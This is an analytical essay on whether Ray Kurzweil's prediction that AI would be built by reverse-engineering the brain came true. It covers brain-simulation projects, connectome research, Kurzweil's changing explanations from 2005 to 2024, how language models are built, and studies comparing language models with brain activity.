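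In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a highly detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre or so of a young rat's cortex. Nobody had traced how the neurons were connected, so the team used software to infer plausible connections from measurements of the cells' shapes and types. The simulation reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it did not see, learn or control a body.

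In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's management and narrow focus, and many thought it far too early to simulate a whole brain. After a change of leadership, the project put more effort into shared databases, software and computing facilities. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but accepts that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

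These projects were closer to whole brain emulation than to Kurzweil's plan, because they started from cellular detail, most of which he wanted to leave out. Their failure shows that a large budget and fast computers cannot make up for missing measurements, but it doesn't show that his method would have failed.

### What does a wiring map leave out?

The worm C. elegans is the best test of whether a scan leads quickly to a working model, because it has only about 300 neurons and researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years. If Kurzweil was right that models lag only slightly behind the data, researchers should have built a good simulation of it long ago.

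OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons send signals to its muscles, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, nothing it touches or smells affects its neurons. Its programmers also had to borrow many settings from other species, because researchers had measured only a small subset of the real worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, does connect the senses, neurons and body in a loop, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive target. Neither model has the real worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning, sleeping and searching for mates.

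Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modelling the underlying biology. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about twenty seconds, after which the predictions failed.

The wiring diagram shows that one neuron connects to another, but often not how strong the connection is or how the second neuron will respond. Those properties depend on molecules that an electron microscope mostly can't identify. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells without passing through any mapped connection. Neuropeptides are one type of these chemicals, and the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them.

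In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not have predicted, partly because of these drifting chemicals. This supports Allen and Greaves's point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.

Research on the fruit fly gives Kurzweil more support. Researchers have used the fly's connectome to build whole-brain models with very simple neurons, which correctly predicted how particular neurons respond during feeding and grooming. The connectome also helped explain how a fly knows which way it is travelling. Earlier recordings had found neurons that track the direction of the fly's head. According to Urai and colleagues, the connectome then revealed a precise offset in the connections between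 two types of cell, which explained how the circuit turns a direction relative to the fly's body into one relative to the outside world.

That is very close to what Kurzweil hoped for, because a detailed scan revealed a compact method that an engineer could write down and reuse. But the circuit was in an insect, neuroscientists had already studied it closely, and the result seems to be the exception so far.

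In mammals, better recordings have often made the problem look harder. One example is the primary visual cortex, for which Kurzweil reported a preliminary model. Urai and colleagues describe three studies by other researchers that recorded large numbers of its neurons in mice. In one, only about 18% responded to the striped patterns researchers normally use. Another used a wider range of images and got responses from up to 70%. The third filmed about 60,000 neurons and found many that did not respond to images at all, and many others whose behaviour existing models could not explain.

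Earlier researchers had missed this because they could record only a few cells at a time and tended to choose those that responded well. The new recordings also showed that an animal's small movements, such as facial twitches, affect neurons across much of the brain, often more strongly than the task it is doing. In this area, closer study did uncover more to explain, as Novella and Allen had both warned it would.

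Other results fit Kurzweil's expectation that the brain's principles are simpler than its tissue. The activity of a large group of neurons is often a mixture of a few basic patterns. In one experiment, researchers recorded about 150 neurons in a leech and found a combined pattern that showed, earlier than any single neuron did, whether the leech was about to swim or crawl. This resembles his gas analogy. But some work on the visual cortex has found activity that does not reduce so neatly to a few patterns, and such patterns do not yet explain how neurons do what they do.

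Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple neuron-by-neuron simulation of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which one leading AI chip can provide. The simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds, so programmers have to spread the work over several chips. Other researchers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters. These were tests of the computers and used simplified neurons and mostly invented connections.

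### Did neuroscience meet its deadlines?

Neuroscientists are far from understanding in detail how all regions of the brain work. Kurzweil's mid-2020s deadline for this has passed. His looser date, the late 2020s, has not, but to meet it researchers would have to produce good models of most of the brain's several hundred regions in about three years, and they have not finished modelling the worm's nervous system or the part of the mammalian cortex they have studied most.

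Kurzweil was vague about what counts as detailed understanding, but his forecast falls short even if a model only has to match experiments on the real region. By that standard, neuroscientists have had no more than partial successes in hearing, the cerebellum, early vision and some insect circuits. They have no working model derived from brain scans for language, planning or most of what people mean by thinking.

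Kurzweil's prediction of software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s also failed, because he expected them to draw on finished models of the brain. Developers have built programs that reproduce many human abilities, but they did not base them on finished models of the brain's regions.

Some of the delay may come from a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or at most about 5,000 if related fields are included. AI companies have spent far more on chips than anyone has on mapping brains. With that much money, researchers could probably have mapped a mouse brain by now. It is less clear that they would have understood it, since the worm's wiring diagram was finished in 1986 and spending more on microscopes would not have explained how the worm's brain works.

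Several people in the field are more hopeful about what comes next. The essay on the emulation report's website notes that in 2005 there was not even a computational model of a worm, while researchers now have complete insect connectomes and several prototype brain models. According to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, perhaps within a decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found many neuroscientists excited by denser recordings and better genetic tools, but also deeply anxious about cuts to US research funding.

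The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, is also optimistic. Its *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", but probably still a few decades away. The functional models Kurzweil wanted by 2025 are an easier goal than emulation, so they could come sooner, but none of these optimists believes that neuroscientists have already built them.

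## How did Kurzweil's explanation change by 2024?

Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps 2029 as the date for human-level AI, but no longer assumes that neuroscientists must explain the brain first. His explanation changed gradually. Between 2009 and 2011 he reduced how much brain science he thought was needed, and in 2012 he proposed a theory of the cortex that required far fewer models than his original plan. By 2024 he credited AI's progress to neural networks and cheap computing.

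### Asking less of neuroscience

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the philosopher David Chalmers raised the idea of emulating whole brains. According to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil replied that nobody was claiming AI would come simply from emulating a brain, and he stressed the engineering instead. His 2005 book had also distinguished emulation from AI.

His reply to Myers in 2010 was a bigger change. In 2005 he had expected scientists to understand every region of the brain in detail by about 2025. Now he wrote that they would understand its basic principles of operation within two decades, or by 2030. This goal was easier, since people can know the basic principles of an engine without being able to build one. The delay is small if we measure it from the late-2020s date in chapter 5 of the earlier book. But Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029, so neuroscientists could have met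 the new deadline and still been too late to help.

He was more modest again in his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves. He wrote that researchers still had to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, but that the methods they found would "guide the development of intelligent systems". Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* quoted the passage and suggested that he lacked interest in emulation without understanding because he expected rapid progress in modelling how the brain is organised, and so saw little need to copy one blindly. It suggested that emulation appeals more to people who expect that understanding to take a long time.

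Commenters on the post correctly noted that Kurzweil's books had always put AI before whole brain emulation. They also said he seemed to have toned down his claims about scanning since a 2007 talk. They are probably right about the general direction, although he had already spoken in 2007 of getting only "some tips" from the brain.

### One algorithm for the neocortex

In *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, Kurzweil proposed a theory of the neocortex that he called the pattern recognition theory of mind. He described the neocortex as where people do their thinking. In a radio interview, he told KCUR (2012) that the most important question about the brain was how the neocortex works.

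He answered that the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of one small module, each with roughly 100 neurons, or some 30 billion neurons altogether. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. When someone reads a word, low-level modules respond to strokes such as the crossbar of a capital A. They send their outputs to modules that recognise letters, which send theirs to modules that recognise words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides one letter, the word module can make the missing letter's module more likely to respond. Kurzweil thought modules much higher up recognise irony, beauty and humour in the same way. A baby builds this hierarchy from experience rather than being born with it.

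In 2005 Kurzweil wanted working models of several hundred brain regions, but he told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the neocortex "all runs the same algorithm", which would make reverse-engineering much easier. He said this went against the spirit of much neuroscience, which assumes that different regions use different algorithms. It also departed from his own earlier plan, at least for the neocortex, and made his view similar to that of Hawkins, whose theory of a single cortical algorithm was by then eight years old. Kurzweil accepted the resemblance but thought his own mathematical method was better at detecting patterns.

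Kurzweil set out some of his evidence in an interview with himself on the *About the Author* page for *How to Create a Mind*. In people born blind, the primary visual cortex, which normally picks out edges and shading, takes on language processing. This is good evidence that cortical tissue is flexible, but it does not show that a single algorithm accounts for thought, because flexible tissue can still work differently in different places once it has developed.

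The theory also led him to lower his estimate of the hardware needed. He now put the brain's processing speed at about 10¹⁴ cps, the bottom of his earlier range, and its memory at 20 billion bytes (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits), about a sixtieth of the memory he gave for functional simulation in 2005.

Kurzweil still said that the algorithms of human intelligence would be found "by reverse-engineering the human brain". He wrote that scanners were improving exponentially and that researchers could now watch new connections form and fire in a living, thinking brain. But he drew his theory from recent neuroscience, thought experiments, and his own work in AI. In one thought experiment, which required no brain scans, he asked readers to recite the alphabet backwards. Most people find this hard, and he inferred that the brain stores memories as ordered sequences.

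Kurzweil's AI work contributed the hierarchical hidden Markov model, which he had helped develop for speech recognition. A hidden Markov model infers a sequence of speech sounds, which the computer can't observe directly, from a microphone signal. It uses the probability that one sound will follow another and the probability that each sound will produce a given signal. In the hierarchical version, a whole model can serve as one unit of a larger model, so that sounds make up words and words make up phrases.

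Kurzweil wrote that the mathematics of the neocortex had turned out to be very similar to this. The similarity is much weaker evidence than it would be if he had found it by studying the brain alone, because he had used his own inventions to develop the theory.

He based his plan for a digital mind on this theory. Engineers would let a hierarchy of recognisers organise itself and would tune its settings with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly make random variations and keep the best. He would add a module that looks for contradictions among the machine's ideas. He thought Blue Brain's molecular detail would make a simulation run too slowly to be educated, and that human-level AI would need a more explicit model of what the cortex does. He was much less enthusiastic about neural networks than about the methods he had used in his speech business.

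Kurzweil gave three reasons why AI had not yet matched people. First, most researchers did not use the fastest supercomputers. Second, most hierarchical models had fairly fixed connections, whereas the brain builds its own hierarchy. Third, engineers had to learn how to educate their machines. Only the second reason has much to do with the brain, and he did not suggest that solving it would require a new generation of brain scanners.

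### The critics

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed the theory for The New Yorker in "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind". He argued that only the name was new, because the idea resembled the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and Hawkins's work even more closely. Marcus also wanted a working computer model as proof, and pointed out that many programs built along similar lines had performed poorly.

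Soon afterwards Marcus discussed the article with Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. He regards the mind as a kluge, a collection of parts that evolution has patched together, so he would not expect one algorithm to explain it. According to Lifeboat Foundation's retrospective on the interview, also titled *Gary Marcus on AI*, he was already arguing at the time that intelligence is more than pattern-matching and that scale alone would not produce real AI.

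Marcus was right to ask for a working model. Kurzweil had speech recognisers, but they did not show that the same method could produce thought. The objection that similar programs had a poor record has turned out to be weaker, because neural networks with many layers soon became very good at recognising images and speech. But their success does not prove Kurzweil's theory right, because engineers did not build them from his 100-neuron modules or from hidden Markov models.

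Other reviewers doubted that the theory explained enough. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out emotion, imagination and reasoning. According to a letter about his review in The New York Review of Books, computers and brains may both recognise patterns but do it differently. If so, a program based on Kurzweil's theory could work well even if the theory is wrong about the brain.

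Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist, complained that nobody could test the theory. He mockingly summed up the plan as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn", which is a fair short description of how developers later built large language models.

The nearest thing to a reply is in the self-interview in How to Create a Mind, where Kurzweil defended Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Critics said Watson used statistics instead of true understanding. Kurzweil answered that people also resolve ambiguous phrases by weighing how likely each meaning is, so if statistics cannot amount to understanding, the brain has no understanding either. This is a reasonable answer to people who dismiss a method because it uses probabilities, but it does not meet Marcus's demand for a model that works.

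### Language work at Google

Kurzweil had wanted to start a company to build a program that understands language. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told him that an independent company would have trouble getting enough data and computing power, and suggested he join Google instead. Kurzweil started there as a director of engineering in January 2013, about two months after his book came out. He joined partly because of Google's rapid progress in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

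In a 2013 interview quoted on Knowen's *Ray Kurzweil* page, Kurzweil said he would call deep learning "hierarchical learning" because the world and language are both hierarchical. The name made deep learning sound like the theory in his book.

His team's later work used neural networks. Talk to Books, which Google released in 2018, let people type a question or statement and searched a large library for sentences that would make a good response. The networks behind it learned from pairs of sentences that follow one another in conversation, and building it did not require scanning a brain.

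### AI's history in the 2024 book

Chapter 2 of *The Singularity Is Nearer* presents the history of AI as a contest between connectionism and the symbolic approach, in which programmers write down rules for solving a problem. Kurzweil learned about both from Marvin Minsky, his teacher at MIT in the 1960s.

Symbolic programs had some early successes. In 1979 expert evaluators found that MYCIN, which used rules to recommend treatments for infections, did at least as well as any of the doctors they compared it with. But each rule added to such a program can conflict with the existing ones. *n* rules have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, counting single rules, and any of them might cause an error. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Most of these will cause no trouble, but eventually the program reaches what Kurzweil calls the complexity ceiling, where a rule that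 fixes one mistake is likely to create several more.

Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, which Kurzweil rejected in 2011, held that intelligence was too complicated for scientists to understand quickly. Kurzweil now makes a similar argument, that the world is too complicated for programmers to describe in rules. Connectionism avoids both problems because the network finds the patterns itself. On page 18 he writes that a main advantage of connectionism is letting people solve problems "without understanding them". He adds that nobody may be able to explain a network's answers, a disadvantage that matters in medicine or law enforcement.

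That sentence is about problems in general, and Kurzweil doesn't apply it to his own forecast. But if engineers can produce intelligent behaviour without understanding it, they don't have to find the brain's principles first. In his 2005 explanation, finding those principles was the main purpose of brain scanning.

Kurzweil's explanation for connectionism's long delay also has little to do with neuroscience. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University, who showed him the Perceptron, a single-layer network that recognised printed letters. It still worked when Kurzweil covered part of a letter but failed when he changed the size or the font. Rosenblatt thought that more layers would solve this, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea.

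By then Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that single-layer networks have strict limits. One example is exclusive-or, where a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
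- With one input on, it must fire, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* can be no greater than *t*. But *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so this is impossible.

Kurzweil writes that the problem needs feedback, but a second layer is enough. He says the proof ended most funding for connectionism and that the approach was largely ignored until the mid-2010s, when computing had become cheap enough to train networks with many layers. He compares connectionism to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials. In this analogy, AI needed better hardware, whereas in 2005 he had expected it to need a closer study of nature.

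This history is too simple. Kurzweil's own 2005 book explained that connectionism revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, but he doesn't name backpropagation here. Rosenblatt's idea needed a good way to train the extra layers as well as faster computers. Kurzweil also presents himself as having seen the value of connectionism in the 1960s, without mentioning that he preferred other methods in 2012. But hidden Markov models also learn from data, so he had long favored learning over handwritten rules.

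One of Kurzweil's anecdotes undermines his original plan more than he seems to notice. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, whose vision research Kurzweil had once cited as evidence that AI could learn from the brain, said that describing the content of an image would take "another cycle of basic research", which he expected to take at least two decades. The following month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it. Kurzweil tells the story to show that experts underestimate AI, but it also shows that engineers succeeded before the basic research that an expert on the brain thought they needed.

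Kurzweil still discusses the brain in the chapter, but now mainly to explain why connectionism succeeded. He acknowledges that researchers devised the method before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised. He describes neural networks as at least roughly modelled on mammalian brains, and says that deep learning is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex". He also retells the fly ball story to explain how the cerebellum controls movement. Shortform's *The Singularity Is Nearer Summary* shows that the book repeats the 2012 theory of 100-neuron modules.

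### What was still missing in 2024?

In *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, Losey reports that Kurzweil identified three weaknesses in the language models of the time. Their contextual memory was too small, so they lost track of earlier parts of a long conversation. They lacked common sense because they had no robust model of how the world works. They were also poor at social interaction, since text does not capture tone of voice and other social cues well. Kurzweil also mentioned hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. He expected developers to overcome the three weaknesses by 2029.

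Kurzweil had discussed the social weakness long before 2024. He told O'Keefe in 2013 that being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly were "the cutting edges of human intelligence". In 2005 he expected machines to learn such things partly from models of the brain's emotional regions. The weaknesses on the 2024 list are faults in existing software, and developers could work on all of them with more computing power, better training and new kinds of data.

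| | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Date for human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| Main source of the software | Methods learned from models of the brain's regions, added to existing AI techniques | Neural networks with many layers, trained on large amounts of data |
| Role of brain scanning | Provides the data for the models | No part in his explanation of why deep learning succeeded |
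| Role of computing | Runs the models, and is ready years before the software | Makes an old software idea practical |
| Remaining obstacles | Finer scanners, models of several hundred regions, and educating the machines | Contextual memory, common sense, social interaction and hallucinations |

The most important change is in the role of cheap computing, which Kurzweil now treats as the main reason the software began to work. This view is closer to Moravec's in the 1990s than to Kurzweil's own in 2005. It also makes better use of his strongest evidence, the long fall in the price of computing, though the price fell more slowly than he had predicted.

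### What is left for brain emulation?

Brain emulation remains in the 2024 book as a way to preserve people. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes Kurzweil's hope that people will back up their brains on a digital system, so that their lives do not end when their bodies fail. He also discusses whether replicas of particular people would be conscious. He thinks they probably would be, because in his view consciousness depends on how the brain arranges information, and a copy could leave out details such as a particular protein.

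Kurzweil does not claim to know how much detail a copy of a brain needs. He calls finding out "one of the major research projects of the next two decades", which would take the work into the 2040s. In 2005 he expected human-level AI to prove the theory needed for uploading. In his 2024 account, AI can reach human level while scientists are still working out what an emulation must include.

According to Losey, Kurzweil's 2024 book also retains the nanobots, which would enter through the bloodstream and connect the neocortex to computers on the internet. Kurzweil expects such connections in the 2030s. He had already proposed this use in 2005, but his account no longer has nanobots collecting the data for AI first.

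### Did Kurzweil acknowledge the change?

Kurzweil emphasises how little his forecast has changed, writing that his prediction of a machine passing the Turing test by 2029 "has been consistent" since 1999. In his introduction, he summarises the 2005 book as a theory about exponential trends in computing, biology and engineering. He does not mention, either there or in his history of AI, that he had expected most of the new software methods to come from reverse-engineering the brain, or that this work has fallen behind schedule.

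Kurzweil may not think he has anything to admit. If deep learning is hierarchical learning, and the neocortex learns the same way, then engineers have arrived at the brain's method without following his schedule for scanning the brain.

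## Do language models count as reverse engineering the brain?

That defence depends on what counts as reverse-engineering the brain. Language models qualify under a loose definition, which covers any network that learns from examples and whose basic unit was inspired by the neuron. A strict definition excludes them because it requires engineers to build software on principles revealed by brain scans.

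### How a language model is built

A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a transformer, a neural network made of similar layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, compares a token with the ones before it and mixes in information from the most relevant, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect whether "river" or "loan" came earlier. The second is a small conventional neural network that processes each token separately. The program also adds information about word order. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

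At the start of training, the model's weights, which set the strength of its connections, are random, and its predictions are useless. Developers run real text through it and score it on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually followed. The usual score is −ln *p*, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a 1% chance scores 4.6, and one that gave it a 50% chance scores 0.7. Backpropagation calculates how the score would change with each weight, and gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the score:

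new weight = old weight − step size × (change in score per unit change in weight)

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns a great deal of grammar and many facts because they help it predict text, even though developers don't program in either.

A model trained only to predict text is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that slogans such as "just autocomplete" leave out this difference between the text-prediction model and the system people use.

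### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient | Main source | Date | Debt to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | McCulloch and Pitts's simplified nerve cell | 1943 | Direct |
| Learning by adjusting connections | Rosenblatt's Perceptron | Late 1950s | Direct but loose |
| Layered networks for vision | Fukushima's neocognitron | 1980 | Direct, with large departures from biology |
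| Reinforcement learning | Research on animal learning, and mathematics | 1980s | Mostly through psychology |
| Next-word prediction | Statistics and information theory | 1910s to 1940s | None |
| Backpropagation | Calculus | 1970s and 1980s | None for the method itself |
| Attention and the transformer | Machine translation | 2014 to 2017 | Little beyond the word "attention" |
| Scale | Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and text from the internet | Mostly since 2010 | None |

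The oldest borrowing from neuroscience is also the clearest. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes how McCulloch and Pitts started from basic facts about nerve cells and proved that networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. Neither they nor Rosenblatt needed to know how any particular brain region works.

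Research on vision contributed more specific ideas. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used electrodes to record from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and found that each responded to light in a particular part of the scene. Kunihiko Fukushima based the neocognitron on their work, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. In these networks, all the detectors of one type are identical copies applied to different parts of the image. Hubel and Wiesel's cells, however, varied in shape, and the area each one covered ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the field of view. Making the detectors identical was unrealistic but very useful, because one set of weights could serve the whole image and the network had far fewer numbers to learn.

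Language models owe these vision networks an indirect debt. Their success in the early 2010s persuaded many researchers that deep learning worked.

Reinforcement learning has a similar history. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of how animals learn that one event predicts another. By 1990 they had a much better model, which used an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. They were explaining largely the same experiments, but had improved the model by working out the mathematics of the problem. Neuroscientists found signs of a similar process in the brain's dopamine system only later in the 1990s. Gershman (2024) concludes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

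The other ingredients have even less to do with the brain. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov counted how often one type of letter follows another in a Pushkin poem, and in 1948 Claude Shannon used tables of such frequencies to generate text that looked a little like English. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 to fix a problem in translation software, which had been compressing each sentence, however long, into a single list of numbers. Attention let the software look back at the individual words instead. In 2017 Google researchers built the transformer around this idea and removed the word-by-word processing of earlier networks. This made the software much better suited to graphics chips, which could now process a whole passage at once during training, but less like a human listener, who hears one word at a time.

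None of these ingredients depended on brain scanning done after 2005. The neuroscience in the table was at least twenty years old by then and came from electrode recordings, anatomy and studies of animal behaviour. The newer ingredients came from computing.

### The strict reading

Language models therefore fail the strict test, although some researchers give neuroscience much more credit. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, concludes that breakthroughs in neuroscience "in large part enabled" the advances in deep learning. Its examples of principles already in use are general ones, such as network architectures. It recommends recent discoveries, including circuits of inhibitory neurons and computations that use the brain's rhythms, for the next generation of AI. This implies that engineers did not build today's language models from those discoveries.

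*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for more research combining neuroscience and AI, has the same difficulty. It says that most engineers don't know how much AI owes to neuroscience, and that leading AI conferences now ignore the brain. That may be a good reason to change how engineers are trained, but it is also evidence that the people who built modern AI were not waiting for results from brain research.

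The same paper has a good answer to the aircraft objection. Pioneers of aviation did study birds, and the brain is a more useful guide to AI than birds are to aircraft design, because many AI researchers want to match everything a person can do, while aircraft designers don't want to match everything a bird can do. *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis 2017) calls the brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and argues that any newly discovered mechanism behind a mental ability would be an excellent candidate for use in AI. These arguments suggest that engineers could learn from the brain, but they don't show that the builders of language models did.

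The borrowings in the table don't fit Kurzweil's prediction even if we count neuroscience that did not come from scans. Counting it is fair, since several of his favourite models did not come from scans either. He predicted that brain research would add new methods to the ones engineers had in 2005. All of these borrowings are older than that, including the artificial neuron, which was already 62 years old in 2005.

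### A compact design, educated by reading

The strongest argument that Kurzweil's forecast partly succeeded is that he described the end result fairly well. A language model is a self-organising system with a compact design, and it learns mostly from text. It also learns language this way, whereas he seems to have expected machines to master language before they could learn by reading.

The sizes of a language model's code and weights also resemble Kurzweil's figures for the genome and the brain. A good programmer can write a basic transformer and its training procedure in under a thousand lines, or roughly 50,000 bytes. The largest model tested in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 billion bytes at two bytes each.

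| | Starting design | After learning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation | Just under 10⁹ bits | 10¹³ bits | About 10,000 times |
| Brain, Kurzweil's figure for uploading | Just under 10⁹ bits | 10¹⁸ bits | About a billion times |
| Llama 2, largest version | About 4 × 10⁵ bits | About 10¹² bits | About 3 million times |

Kurzweil was right that a capable learning system could have a short description, rather than the trillions of lines of code some critics expected.

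The analogy is limited because the size of the starting design depends heavily on what we count. Like the genome, a thousand lines of code do nothing without the machinery that runs them, in this case an operating system, mathematical libraries and chips. AI companies also use much longer programs to coordinate thousands of chips.

A bigger difference between language models and brains is how much language they learn from. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) studied a family of fairly small models trained on 300 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read that much. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount, so the genome must provide some help with learning that a language model's code lacks. Kurzweil hoped to find this kind of method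 by studying the brain, but developers managed without it by using far more text.

It is also unclear what part of a brain a weight corresponds to. Hong and colleagues estimate that a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 150 million synapses. At that density, a cubic centimetre would hold about 150 billion, more than twice the number of weights in the Llama model. But because a synapse is a complicated living structure and a weight is a single number, even an exact match between the totals would not show that the systems work in the same way.

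### Do language models resemble brains?

Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by giving people and language models the same story. They fit a formula that predicts activity at one place in the brain from the numbers a model produces for each word, then test it on a part of the story they had held back. If the formula predicts better than chance, the model's numbers contain some of the same information as the brain activity.

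*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study timing. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains listened to a half-hour podcast. The researchers ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, and found when each layer best predicted the brain's response to a word. In a region that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, deeper layers matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's position and its delay was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was above 0.9 in two other language areas and absent in one closer to where the brain first processes sound. The team repeated the finding with Llama 2.

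The 0.85 is an impressive match, but it describes the order of the layers, not how accurately the model predicts brain activity. It comes from the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had guessed correctly.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a larger group. The study used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and divided the brain into 416 regions. Language models predicted activity in many regions, and the pattern was similar in all three languages. But most of the models' layers predicted activity about equally well in most regions, with no steady progression from simple to advanced regions. The scanner took one image every two seconds, too slow to detect the split-second delays that Goldstein's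 team measured, so both findings could be correct.

Yang and colleagues also tried simple word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. The transformer, which takes context into account, did not consistently beat them. If a fixed table of word meanings predicts brain activity about as well as a transformer does, a good prediction is weak evidence that the transformer processes language as a brain does. The test may have put the transformer at a disadvantage, because it received only one sentence at a time. Hong and colleagues gave their models as much context as they could take, and those models clearly beat the simple vectors at predicting signals from 160 electrodes. Predictions improved with model size, up to about 7 billion weights.

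Some of the apparent resemblance between language models and brains comes from poor methods. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested simple alternatives, such as how fast the words arrive and where they come in the text. These did about as well as trained language models on the data they examined, and fully explained the scores of untrained ones. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) found that none of 146 comparisons passed all of the study's controls. However, a real but modest resemblance could easily have failed, because each comparison had to pass every control and few independent recordings were available.

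Other evidence is harder to dismiss. According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to produce sentences that raised or lowered activity in the brain's language network as intended. A model that predicts the effect of new sentences has probably captured something real about how the brain responds to language.

Even a strong resemblance between language models and the brain would not show that the models were derived from it. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately but are similar because both have to form an image. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Alignment between Brains and AI* to explain their study of 630 AI models. Among the 36 language models, those that scored higher on standard tests also resembled the brain more closely (a correlation of 0.89), although developers had not trained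 them to do so.

That number should be read with some caution. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the similarity measure that Shen's team used on their own data, and it gave similar scores to real text and random strings of words. They also found that the link between predicting words and resembling the brain weakened once models became better than people at prediction. But if Shen and colleagues are right, their result suggests that the resemblance didn't come from copying the brain, since it appeared while developers were trying to improve performance.

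Shared material could explain much of the resemblance between language models and brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) suggests that brains and neural networks become alike because they face similar tasks and data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks with different designs also come to resemble one another, but describes the extent of their match with brains as still controversial. Language models learn from sentences that people wrote for other people to understand, so it would be surprising if they had nothing in common with brains.

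*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that this explanation is too quick. Evolution and gradient descent are such different processes that a match between their results suggests a deeper constraint on how any system can represent the world. That would support Kurzweil's belief that intelligence has general principles, and perhaps his later claim that deep learning and the neocortex have much in common. But it would also mean that engineers can find those principles without studying a brain. To show that they came from the brain, we would need a record of engineers building a particular finding about it into their software. For language models, that record contains the old borrowings in the table but nothing from the scanning programme Kurzweil described.

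### Could the loose reading have failed?

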